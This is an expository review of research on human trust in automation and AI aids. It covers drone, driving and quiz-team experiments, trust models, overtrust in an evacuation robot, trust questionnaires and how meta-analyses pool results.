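If predictability matters, warning people about a fault should reduce how much the fault damages their trust. In some experiments, faults announced in advance did not necessarily lower trust. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this is because a warning removes some of the uncertainty about using the machine, and so some of the risk. For example, a drone pilot who discovers without warning that the landing sensor fails over water has to wonder what else might be wrong.

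Warnings can also reduce trust before anything goes wrong. Among the driving studies that Jieun Lee reviews, Beggiato and Krems (2013) found that people initially trusted an automated driving system less if its introduction mentioned potentially critical situations. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) likewise found lower early trust among drivers who had heard about a system's limitations. These findings are compatible with those Lewis and colleagues cite, because the warning and the later fault are separate events. Drivers may lower their trust when they hear about a limitation and then have no reason to lower it again when they encounter it. Their trust would then be better calibrated from the start.

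An explanation seems to do less for trust if it comes after a failure. Du and colleagues (2019) found that drivers who received information before a failure trusted the automation more than those who received it afterwards. Jieun Lee cites work by Körber and colleagues (2018) suggesting that an explanation after a failure does little for trust compared with a description in advance. Drivers may hear an explanation as an excuse if it comes too late for them to act on.

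Her own driving experiment gives less support to the idea that predictability matters. Drivers in a simulator used a partially automated car that failed either because it reached a known design limit or because it malfunctioned. She expected trust to recover after the first kind of failure, which a driver can anticipate, but not after the second. Instead, drivers seemed to care more about whether a failure had happened than about which kind it was, perhaps because knowing the cause does little to reassure them when a failure could lead to a crash.

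People's expectations also affect how much an error damages their trust. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect automation to be flawless and so give too much weight to the errors they see. Citing a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, Jieun Lee writes that people who expect perfection may stop using an aid when it falls short. She lists the same group's 2003 study among those in which trust fell after a failure but recovered with further experience. However, operators who abandon an aid after its first visible error don't get the experience that could restore their trust.

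### How far distrust spreads

Muir and Moray found that when operators distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less. They did not extend their distrust to an independent component in the same plant, or to other systems. For example, Muir and Moray found no significant effects for the valve that sorted the milk.

Treating the machines as independent was reasonable in the dairy. A pump that misreports its flow may well have other problems, but its fault is almost no evidence of a fault in a valve. Treating ten delivery drones as independent would be riskier. If one drone misjudges a landing because a stone has cracked its camera, the pilot can go on trusting the other nine. But if the cause is an error in software that all ten run, the pilot should trust the others less too, even though they haven't failed yet. The pilot therefore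 needs to know what caused a fault to decide whether to trust the other drones less.

### The cost of steady performance

A disadvantage of predictable automation is that operators may stop watching it. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators likewise more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

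Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how an automatic system's reliability affects people's ability to notice its failures. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability was defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed low or stayed high throughout for some people, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

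After about 20 minutes of monitoring automation alongside other tasks, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Constant reliability therefore impaired detection when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they do for a pilot controlling several drones.

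Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency and described their results as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Moray's objection to other studies of complacency implies that the word may be unfair. People with steady automation had less reason to keep checking it, and may have sensibly given their attention to tracking and fuel. Still, the comparison is better evidence than a missed failure by itself, because the group with changing automation detected more failures while doing the same tasks. To show that the extra checking was worth the effort, one would also have to weigh the failures they caught against any decline in their other work.

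In the dairy, an erratic pump reduced trust, and an operator may switch off a machine he distrusts, so these findings don't justify making automation erratic. The two experiments also varied different things. Muir and Moray varied the errors in a pump's output, while Parasuraman and colleagues varied how often a monitoring routine failed from one ten-minute period to the next. Operators may benefit from automation that fails in predictable ways but at unpredictable times, because they would know what to look for and still have a reason to keep checking.

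### Misses and false alarms

A collision warning can give a false alarm or miss a real danger, and designers often have to accept more of one error to reduce the other. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, give the example of systems that detect mines in sonar images. Designers make these systems report mines readily to reduce the risk of missing one, but this causes many false alarms.

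In an invented example, a drone pilot has 100 encounters with other aircraft, 50 of them dangerous. He could use either of two warning systems, each right 70% of the time.

| Warning system | Right when it sounds | Right when it is silent | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 50 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 70 of 100 |
| Prone to misses | 20 of 20 | 50 of 80 | 70 of 100 |

With the first system, the pilot can safely relax when it is silent but has reason to doubt its alarms. With the second, he should act on every alarm and keep looking out for aircraft when it is silent. He could not tell which of these to do from the overall figure of 70%.

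People adjust in roughly this way, so *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) treats drone operators' compliance and reliance separately, using both terms in the narrow sense that alarm researchers do. But it wasn't clear whether false alarms and misses had different effects because people trusted the systems differently or because false alarms are easier to notice.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) compared misses and false alarms that were equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one type of error or the other. Both types lowered trust by a similar amount, but people complied more with the aid prone to misses and relied more on the one prone to false alarms.

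*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), which shares an author with the previous paper, gives further details of what appears to be the same experiment. One aid was always right, and the other two were right 70% of the time. Trust grew during the experiment only among people with the perfect aid. Statistically, changes in trust helped to explain the effect of errors on compliance, but not on reliance. A trust questionnaire would therefore have shown that both faulty aids had a problem, but not how people would respond to it.

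Attitude and behaviour can also differ in other ways. Lewis and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot's errors lowered people's opinion of its reliability but did not affect whether they followed its advice. Lee and See describe a study by Bliss and colleagues in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings. Their responses improved when gossip led them to believe that the false-alarm rate was lower than it was, although the machine had not changed.

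Outside the laboratory, false alarms and misses are seldom equally noticeable. A false alarm is loud, and the pilot soon finds that no other aircraft is nearby. If the system misses an approaching aircraft that passes at a safe distance, the pilot may never know. False alarms may therefore reduce the pilot's trust more than they should, while misses may leave it too high. Jackson and colleagues had to make both errors equally visible to isolate the effect of each, so their finding that both reduce trust equally may not hold for working pilots.

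### Quiz teams and language models

Most of these experiments involved machines that did one narrow task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how people rely on language models, whose competence varies widely between questions. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The systems' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

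In one part of the game, any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it. If the answer was wrong, the team lost points and could not try that question again. Teams could mute an AI teammate beforehand, but an unmuted one answered without consulting them. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the system.

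An AI system's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it, so competence mattered here as it did in the dairy. Players also muted the systems up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have with the systems always active. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. About 73% came too late, after the AI system might already have lost points, and 18% came too early. The early decisions were further off, coming almost ten questions before the best moment on average. This is a demanding standard, because players would have had to know how the rest of the game would go to identify the best moment.

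In the other part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with their confidence scores and explanations, and then decided what to submit. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. When a team's first answer was wrong and an AI teammate was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer in 3.9% of cases. When a team's first answer was right, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time.

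Those rates are remarkably low and hard to reconcile with some of the paper's other figures. Teams switched answers only 82% of the time when both AI systems gave the same correct answer, and 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one was right. The percentages may refer to different sets of questions. Teams also did much worse than average in some situations. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. When both AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

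A confidence score is supposed to make a machine more predictable by warning people when it is likely to be wrong. These scores failed to give that warning when teams needed it most. Decisions that teams based on the scores were right only 52% of the time, and when humans and AI disagreed, the scores were little better than chance at identifying the correct answer. The players' AI teammates were often competent, but their failures were hard to anticipate, which made them harder to manage than a constant error of 10% would have been.

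The tournaments show which features of an answer correlated with players' choices, but not which caused them. A system that expressed high confidence may also have given a better explanation or had an easier question. Gor and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend experiments that vary confidence and explanations at random.

### Rare faults and real danger

Experimenters make faults frequent because rare ones would take too long to study. Suppose a drone develops a motor fault once in a thousand flights. If each participant supervised 100 simulated flights, nine out of ten would never see a fault, and each would need about 10,000 flights to see ten. In the dairy experiment, eight of the nine plants were faulty. Yamani calls the error rate of around 30% in the earlier drone experiments unrealistically high, and his next experiment uses much more reliable automation. Gor and colleagues'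 question writers deliberately exploited known weaknesses of AI.

Unlike people who see faults every few minutes, an operator who has seen none for a year has little reason to expect one, and he may well monitor less than the participants did in any of these experiments. His trust might also fall further after a fault, or he might dismiss it as a fluke. Short experiments provide no direct evidence on these questions. Parasuraman and colleagues' sessions totaled two hours, and each session of the quiz tournament lasted about two hours.

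The experiments also differ from real operations in that they put nobody in danger. A failure in the simulated dairy could not hurt anyone. Jieun Lee suggests that predictability mattered less to her students than to the professional rail operators whom Balfe and colleagues studied in 2018 partly because the students knew they were safe and would face no penalty for performing poorly. The quiz players were more experienced and cared about winning, but the top prize was $150. Lewis and colleagues report that once people have lost trust in automation, they take longer to start using it again when the risk is high. If so, trust may recover more slowly after a real accident than it did in the simulated dairy.

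Lee and See call simulations like the dairy "microworlds". They keep the essential elements of a real system and remove the complications that would make a controlled experiment impossible. What counts as a complication is partly the experimenter's judgement. Lee and See quote a worker who could tell how a boiler was running from its sounds and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computers cut him off from those cues. Operators of the simulated pump had only a screen, so they couldn't listen to the pump when its display was wrong.

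## Experiments on task complexity and past experience

John Lee and Neville Moray's 1994 work with the simulated dairy supported the idea that operators hand over a task when they trust the machine more than themselves. Trust in the machine alone therefore doesn't predict whether an operator will use it. Suppose a drone pilot rates his trust in the landing software at 6 out of 10. On a calm day he rates his confidence in his own landing at 8, so he flies by hand. In gusty wind his confidence drops to 4 and he leaves the landing to the software, though his trust in it hasn't changed.

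If Lee and Moray are right, harder tasks should increase reliance whenever they make operators less self-confident. Experience should change reliance by altering either trust or self-confidence. Later experiments partly support both predictions.

### Trucks and barcodes

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. In the first, 155 students did two jobs at once in a simulated warehouse. On one half of the screen a truck slowly filled with packages, and once it was full the students had three seconds to dispatch it. On the other half they matched four-letter barcodes. In the harder version of the task, the barcodes used letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C. An automatic alert told the students when to dispatch, but made two mistakes in every 15 trucks.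 They tried each version with and without the alert, then chose whether to have it for the next block.

The harder barcodes reduced matching accuracy from 93% to 81% and dispatching performance from 63% to 57%, but the students did not choose the alert significantly more often. Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand had barely changed (6.6 out of 10 with easy barcodes and 6.3 with hard ones), so Lee and Moray's theory would not predict more reliance. Students who never chose the alert also trusted it less, and themselves more, than those who chose it at least once. But Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after the students had made their choice and worked with it, so some may have given answers that justified their choice.

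Students who first did the job without the alert chose the alert more often than those who started with it. Patton had expected the opposite, on the theory that people prefer what they learned with. Perhaps the alert's benefit was easier to notice after working without it. The gap between trust and self-confidence was almost the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, avoided the problem of timing by asking people for their ratings before each decision. In each round, the 240 participants chose whether to answer a question themselves or let a simulated AI assistant answer it. The odds of delegating were about 21% higher when someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher on a 100-point scale, and about 14% lower when their self-confidence was ten points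 higher. The paper emphasises beliefs about the AI over self-confidence, but the two effects are fairly close in size in the analysis that includes both.

### Finding a hostile ship

Patton's other two experiments made the automated task itself harder. Participants moved a ship around a screen and watched how other ships responded. One of these was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it. An automated aid highlighted suspicious ships in yellow, or in red when it was more confident.

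In the second experiment, 50 people faced 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. They worked by hand for four blocks, used the aid for four more, and chose whether to use it in the last two. The aid raised correct answers from 26% to 43%. Use of the aid did not differ significantly across the four levels of difficulty. When Patton compared only the extremes, people used it in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20. That difference was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence because Patton chose the comparison after the overall test had found no significant difference.

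People who did badly by hand were no more likely to use the aid than those who did well. Some kept refusing it even though they found the hostile ship less than a fifth of the time without it. After each trial, they learned whether they had been right but not whether the aid had been, so they may have found it hard to judge how useful the aid was.

In the third experiment, Patton tried to change how difficult a task seemed without changing the task. Some of the 86 participants saw two ships and then fifteen, while others saw 28 and then fifteen. Patton expected fifteen ships to seem harder after two than after 28. They did not, so the experiment could not answer its main question. But it produced much clearer differences between easy and hard tasks.

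| Other ships | Correct answers | Rated difficulty (out of 5) | Trust minus self-confidence | Trials in which people chose the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.4 | −0.1 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 4.3 | 1.2 | 83% |

Increasing the number of ships from two to 15 made people less confident in themselves, while their trust in the aid stayed about the same. They also used the aid far more, as Lee and Moray would predict. From 15 to 28 ships, neither self-confidence nor use changed significantly.

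Patton states in the abstract that perceived workload influenced use of the aid. The averages in the table fit that claim, but people who found the task harder than others did were no more likely to use the aid. When Patton put all the measures into one statistical model, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use, while perceived workload, perceived difficulty and trust did not. The gap between trust and self-confidence accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in use, so most of what led people to choose the aid remains unexplained.

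### Seventeen Army aviators

Students and online volunteers may choose differently from professional pilots. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator used a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other to do four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring a system for faults.

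Automation was available for every task. The aviators could switch it on unprompted, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which counts as compliance. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. At the start, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this system. They also rated their workload repeatedly during the trials.

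Using the automation improved performance. The task score rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time the automation was on. The automation did not make the work feel easier, possibly because the aviators kept checking it.

Reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both 70% and 90% reliability seemed good enough. The aviators may also have failed to notice the difference, since they had five minutes at a time to judge automation across four competing tasks. Ranes and colleagues do not report whether the aviators trusted the more reliable version more, which would help distinguish these explanations.

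Trust did not predict use either. Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust automation gave this system higher trust ratings, but neither score was related to how long they left it on, how often they delegated or whether they accepted prompts. With only 17 people, however, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The correlation between trust and use in Patton's third experiment was only 0.12, and the Army study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. It also did not measure self-confidence, so it cannot test Lee and Moray's comparison.

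Delegation depended heavily on the type of task. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking are natural tasks to hand over because they need constant adjustment, but answering a radio call may take hardly more effort than switching on the automation to answer it.

The average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. The type of task made no significant difference to compliance. Delegation was more strongly associated than compliance with leaving the automation on for a long time. Ranes and colleagues think this suggests that operators use automation more when they have chosen it themselves. Another possible explanation is that aviators delegated the tasks they wanted automated for the whole trial.

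### Why harder tasks do not always increase reliance

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether people depend more on automation as tasks get harder. According to Patton, studies of automation that is always present usually find that they do, while several older studies of automation that people can switch on and off found no such effect. Ranes and colleagues cite evidence that operators under heavy demands sometimes turn automation off because they feel vulnerable or want more control.

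A task can be hard in several ways. Gusty wind makes a drone landing more difficult, regardless of how hard the pilot finds it. Perceived workload is how demanding the pilot finds the work, and it can differ between two pilots in the same wind. A second task, such as a radio call about another drone, competes for the pilot's attention without making the landing itself harder.

| Experiment | What became harder | Competing tasks | What happened |
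|---|---|---|---|
| Patton, trucks | The barcode task, which was not automated | Yes | No significant change in use |
| Patton, ships | The automated task | No | Use rose, most clearly between very easy and hard versions |
| Ranes and colleagues | Perceived workload rose and fell during the trial | Yes | Aviators accepted more prompts when workload was higher |
| Jeevanandam and Jain | The road, which the car could handle | No | Trust tended to fall, and perceived risk and workload to rise |

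The last row comes from Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Sixteen people travelled through a simulated city in a car that could drive the whole route without error, though the researchers did not tell them so. The route included construction zones, where workers moved about and the car had to merge into another lane. The researchers fitted a separate model to each driver, in which the driver used the automation if trust was high enough, perceived risk low enough or workload high enough. Trust, perceived risk or both explained most of the changes in reliance that the models could account for. Workload mattered for only one driver, probably because nobody had anything else to do.

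These results may differ because added difficulty can affect how operators compare themselves with the automation in several ways. A harder task can reduce their confidence in themselves, which favours using the automation. It can also make them doubt the automation or worry more about a crash, which favours taking over. A competing task gives them a reason to hand something over even if their confidence in themselves and in the automation stays the same. That reason may have been weak in Patton's warehouse, because the alert signalled when to dispatch a truck but students still had to dispatch it themselves.

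Whether operators *should* rely on automation more when a task gets harder depends on whose performance drops more, the person's or the machine's. Patton's aid highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time when there were five ships but only 62% when there were twenty. People's own accuracy also fell, and the aid's benefit did not differ significantly between difficulty levels. Using the aid therefore still made sense, whereas relying on the drone software in fog did not.

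### How successes and failures change trust

An operator who watches a machine work gains evidence about it each time it succeeds or fails. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn this into a simple model. They describe trust with two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The starting values of *a* and *b* represent what the operator believes before seeing the machine work. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. Both amounts differ from person to person, but for most people a failure adds more than a success.

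Suppose a pilot starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 4, which makes his trust 8/12, or 0.67. For him, each safe landing adds 1 to *a* and each bad landing adds 5 to *b*. Ten safe landings raise *a* to 18 and his trust to 18/22, or 0.82. One bad landing then raises *b* to 9 and lowers his trust to 18/27, or 0.67, which cancels the gain from all ten safe landings.

The same failure would lower his trust less if it came later. After 100 safe landings his trust would be 0.96, and one bad landing would reduce it only to 0.92, because the totals would be so large that no single event could change their ratio much. The model thus reproduces an earlier finding by Yang and others that trust becomes more stable as people gain experience with a machine.

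However, even long experience may not bring a pilot's trust in line with the drone's actual reliability if he gives successes and failures unequal weight. If the drone lands well 90% of the time and he counts each failure five times, his trust will approach 0.64. With equal weights, it would approach 0.90. A trust rating isn't an estimate of probability, so 0.64 does not prove that he trusts the drone too little. He may have good reason to give failures more weight if a bad landing could injure somebody.

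Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials. The drones looked for threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and people rated their trust after every trial. For each person, the model was trained on data from the other 38 and on that person's first ten ratings. It then predicted the remaining ratings, with a new rating to correct it every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's work and 0.139 for another model, though Guo and Yang had modified both to use only the drones' record of success. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error of Guo and Yang's model rose to 0.085.

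The model assumes that the machine's reliability stays the same and that the operator learns at once whether it has succeeded. These assumptions may not hold for a delivery drone, because regular software updates can change its reliability and it may occasionally leave a parcel at the wrong address without anybody noticing. The experiment also lasted only about an hour.

### Three patterns of trust

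The model fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang used a clustering program to group the 39 participants by how well it fitted them and how low their trust was. *Bayesian decision makers* changed their trust roughly as the model predicted. *Oscillators'* trust swung up and down far more. *Disbelievers* trusted the drones very little throughout, and four people reported almost no trust in nearly every trial, whatever the drones did.

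The name "Bayesian" fits the first group only loosely. It means that these people's trust follows a steady rule, but that rule may be biased, whereas a strict Bayesian calculation of a machine's reliability would count one failure exactly as much as one success.

Other experiments have found the same three groups. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found them among people who received recommendations from a robot over a series of linked decisions. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found them among 130 people whose threat detector was only 62% to 70% reliable. In the least reliable condition, just 8 of its 44 alarms were real. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking, and checking was often sensible because the detector was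 so unreliable.

The groups are useful descriptions, but people may not fall naturally into three types, because a clustering program will divide almost any collection of people into groups. The same laboratory also contributed to all three studies. The personality findings are only partly consistent. Bhat and colleagues found that disbelievers were less extraverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot. In Chung and Yang's study, disbelievers again had low expectations but tended to be more neurotic, while oscillators scored higher on extraversion, among other traits. Chung and Yang found differences in seven of the 28 characteristics they examined, and with that many comparisons, one or two differences would probably appear by chance.

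Those seven characteristics predicted a person's group with 70% accuracy. That is less impressive if most people are Bayesian decision makers, as they were in Guo and Yang's data, because putting everyone in that group would also be fairly accurate. An employer could hardly justify choosing drone pilots this way. The low expectations found in both studies may be more useful to know about, because training can change expectations more easily than personality.

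### First impressions and short rides

In Guo and Yang's model, an early failure causes a larger immediate drop in trust than a late one, but its timing doesn't affect the final level of trust. If the pilot's bad landing comes first, his trust falls from 0.67 to 0.47, and ten safe landings then bring it back to 0.67. This is the same level as when the bad landing came last, because the totals of safe and bad landings are the same. First impressions would therefore have no more lasting effect than later experiences.

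Real people seem to be more sensitive to order. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier work in which first impressions of an AI system influenced how much people later relied on it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) suggests that recent experience may carry extra weight. In its experiment, 80 people searched a hidden grid for unusual circles alongside automated searchers, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of what they found. The order in which people met good and bad searchers affected their trust. Extra weight for early events and extra weight for recent ones depart from the model in different ways, but both could occur if people forget the middle of a long series.

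Between 2016 and 2018, Jaguar Land Rover used real vehicles to study how the timing of bad events affects trust. Proctor's *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* describes trials in which people rode in a driverless pod at about six miles an hour and rated their trust after each trip. A bad event, such as a near miss, could undo their trust, and its effect depended on whether it happened on the first trip or the fifth.

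The trials also compared eight four-minute rides with four eight-minute rides. Both add up to 32 minutes, but people who took the shorter rides reported more trust. Guo and Yang's model can explain this if passengers count each completed trip as one success, however long it lasts. If *a* starts at 8 and *b* at 4, eight successes would raise trust to 0.80 and four to 0.75. Getting in and out of the pod more often may also have made it feel more familiar. Answering the trust question may itself have had an effect, since people who took more rides answered it twice as often.

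If a manufacturer offered many short demonstrations, customers would probably trust the vehicle more, but they wouldn't necessarily know more about it. Eight trips along the same quiet path give a passenger little information about how a pod behaves in traffic. Eight short trips in different conditions would be a better basis for trust, even if they increased it less.

### Experience carried over from other tasks

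Operators usually approach a machine with some expectations. Biswas and colleagues measured how much people carry expectations from one task to another when the same AI assistant does both. Participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each in random order. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

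People carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next. After accounting for that earlier estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no further effect.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a bias, which seems too strict. A person who doesn't know how an assistant works can reasonably take good travel plans as some evidence that it will also describe pictures well. Carrying over three points in ten might even be sensible in general, though it misled people here because the researchers had set the three accuracies independently.

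Within each task, people changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as a Bayesian calculation would require. The researchers worked out the correct change for each person by asking in advance what that person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds that belief about as firmly as if it were based on four earlier answers. One correct answer should raise the estimate to 68%, but the typical participant would have raised it to about 64%.

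Slow updating is compatible with Guo and Yang's finding that one failure can outweigh several successes, because people can give failures more weight and still change their minds too slowly after either. Slow updating keeps operators attached to their first expectations for longer, which is a problem when a machine's accuracy differs greatly between tasks. If an assistant has just answered nine picture questions correctly, ten rounds may be too few for an operator to learn that it gets most grammar questions wrong.

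Expectations can also spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite experiments by Richardson and others in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In the simulated dairy, by contrast, distrust of a faulty pump did not spread to independent equipment. Perhaps operators could see that a pump and a valve were separate machines, whereas people who know little about algorithms may assume they are all alike. A pilot who has had trouble with one company's drones may therefore distrust another company's from the start.

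### The evacuation robot

Sometimes bad experience seems to have no effect. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot offered to lead the way out, and all 26 people followed it, although it had guided half of them badly minutes before. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

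Guo and Yang's model would predict lower trust among the volunteers who had seen the robot fail. Their trust may have fallen even though they still followed it. Lee and Moray's comparison offers one explanation. People will follow the robot if smoke and an alarm reduce their confidence in finding their own way more than the earlier failure reduced their trust in the robot. The volunteers knew one way out, but they may not have thought of it under pressure.

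The participants may also have suspected that the fire was not real, or assumed that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger. In that case they were relying on the researchers more than on the robot, and might behave differently in a real fire. But people in real buildings make similar assumptions. Someone who follows an evacuation robot after watching it get lost may reason that the building's owner would not have installed it unless it worked.

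## What questionnaires and pooled studies show

The volunteers' behaviour in Robinette's evacuation experiment doesn't reveal whether they trusted the robot. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. Because so many studies collect ratings, other researchers can pool the data and compare possible causes of trust. But pooling assumes that different questionnaires measure the same attitude, and the results matter to operators only if that attitude affects what they do.

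### Twelve statements about a system

The most widely used questionnaire dates from 2000. Jian, Bisantz and Drury identified groups of words that people connected with trust in machines, then wrote 12 statements based on them. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reprints the full list.

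None of the statements is about whether the operator can predict what the system will do. An operator who had learned to correct for the simulated dairy pump's constant error would have no obvious way to report that.

To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the unfavourable statements, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Jian and her colleagues made that assumption because people who rated one high tended to rate the other low. Scharowski and colleagues tested it on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. A statistical model with a single attitude fitted the answers poorly, while one with separate attitudes for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

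Suppose one drone pilot thinks his drones are excellent but worries about what they could do to people below. He answers 7 to every favourable statement and 5 to every unfavourable one, which gives him a score of 5.3. A second pilot is mildly pleased with his drones and hardly worried, so he answers 5 to the favourable statements and 2 to the unfavourable ones, and scores 5.4. Their scores are almost the same, but the first pilot will probably check his drones much more often.

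Still, trust and distrust may be less separate than they appear in the statistics. All the distrust statements are worded negatively, and people sometimes answer negative statements differently whatever the subject.

A single score can also distinguish good systems from bad ones if the contrast is large. McGrath and colleagues asked 270 Americans to imagine using a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. Each person read that the system had served them either well or badly in the past. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the good systems. But the good and bad systems were described very differently. The bad phone assistant, for example, had tied its user to a six-month contract with poor reception and too little data.

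### Two scales that barely agree

In 2017, Eric Chancey and colleagues adapted an older questionnaire to fit Lee and See's theory, with separate statements for performance, process and purpose. If their scale and Jian's both measure trust in automation, people who score high on one should score high on the other.

Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found only a weak relationship between Jian's and Chancey's trust scales. They reanalysed the answers of 129 students who had used an imperfect alarm in four flight-simulator experiments. As earlier work suggested, Jian's scale measured trust and distrust as separate factors, and Chancey's did the same for performance, process and purpose. Higher trust ratings on Jian's scale went with somewhat higher ratings on all three parts of Chancey's, but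 distrust ratings did not predict any of the three.

The choice of scale also changed the conclusions of individual experiments. In one of the four, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust in the alarm than students who did two, but only on Jian's scale. In another, a harder tracking task lowered trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's. Because the two scales measured different things, a result from one might seem to contradict a result from the other.

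The comparison is limited because all 129 students used the same simple type of alarm and Chancey himself was one of the researchers. But it does mean that a score on one scale cannot substitute for a score on the other. When two studies disagree about whether workload affects trust, the first thing to check is whether they used different questionnaires.

Researchers make studies harder to compare by altering the questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues report an estimate that more than half of publications modify a validated trust scale, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few check whether the new version is still valid. Other researchers write their own questions, and a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues found more than 30 measures of trust in use.

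### How pooling works

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. To do this, researchers convert each result into an effect size, a number that doesn't depend on the units of the original measurement.

One common effect size is the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.26 means they share about 7%.

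Another measure is the standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose pilots rate a reliable drone at 64 out of 100 on average and an unreliable one at 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Then *d* is 14/20, or 0.7. Some researchers use *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples.

Larger studies normally count for more in the pooled average. If a study of 20 people finds a correlation of 0.50 and a study of 180 people finds 0.10, the weighted average is 0.14, compared with an unweighted average of 0.30. Weighting reduces the influence of chance, but it cannot correct for unpublished results or for studies that measured different things.

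### Which causes of trust stand out

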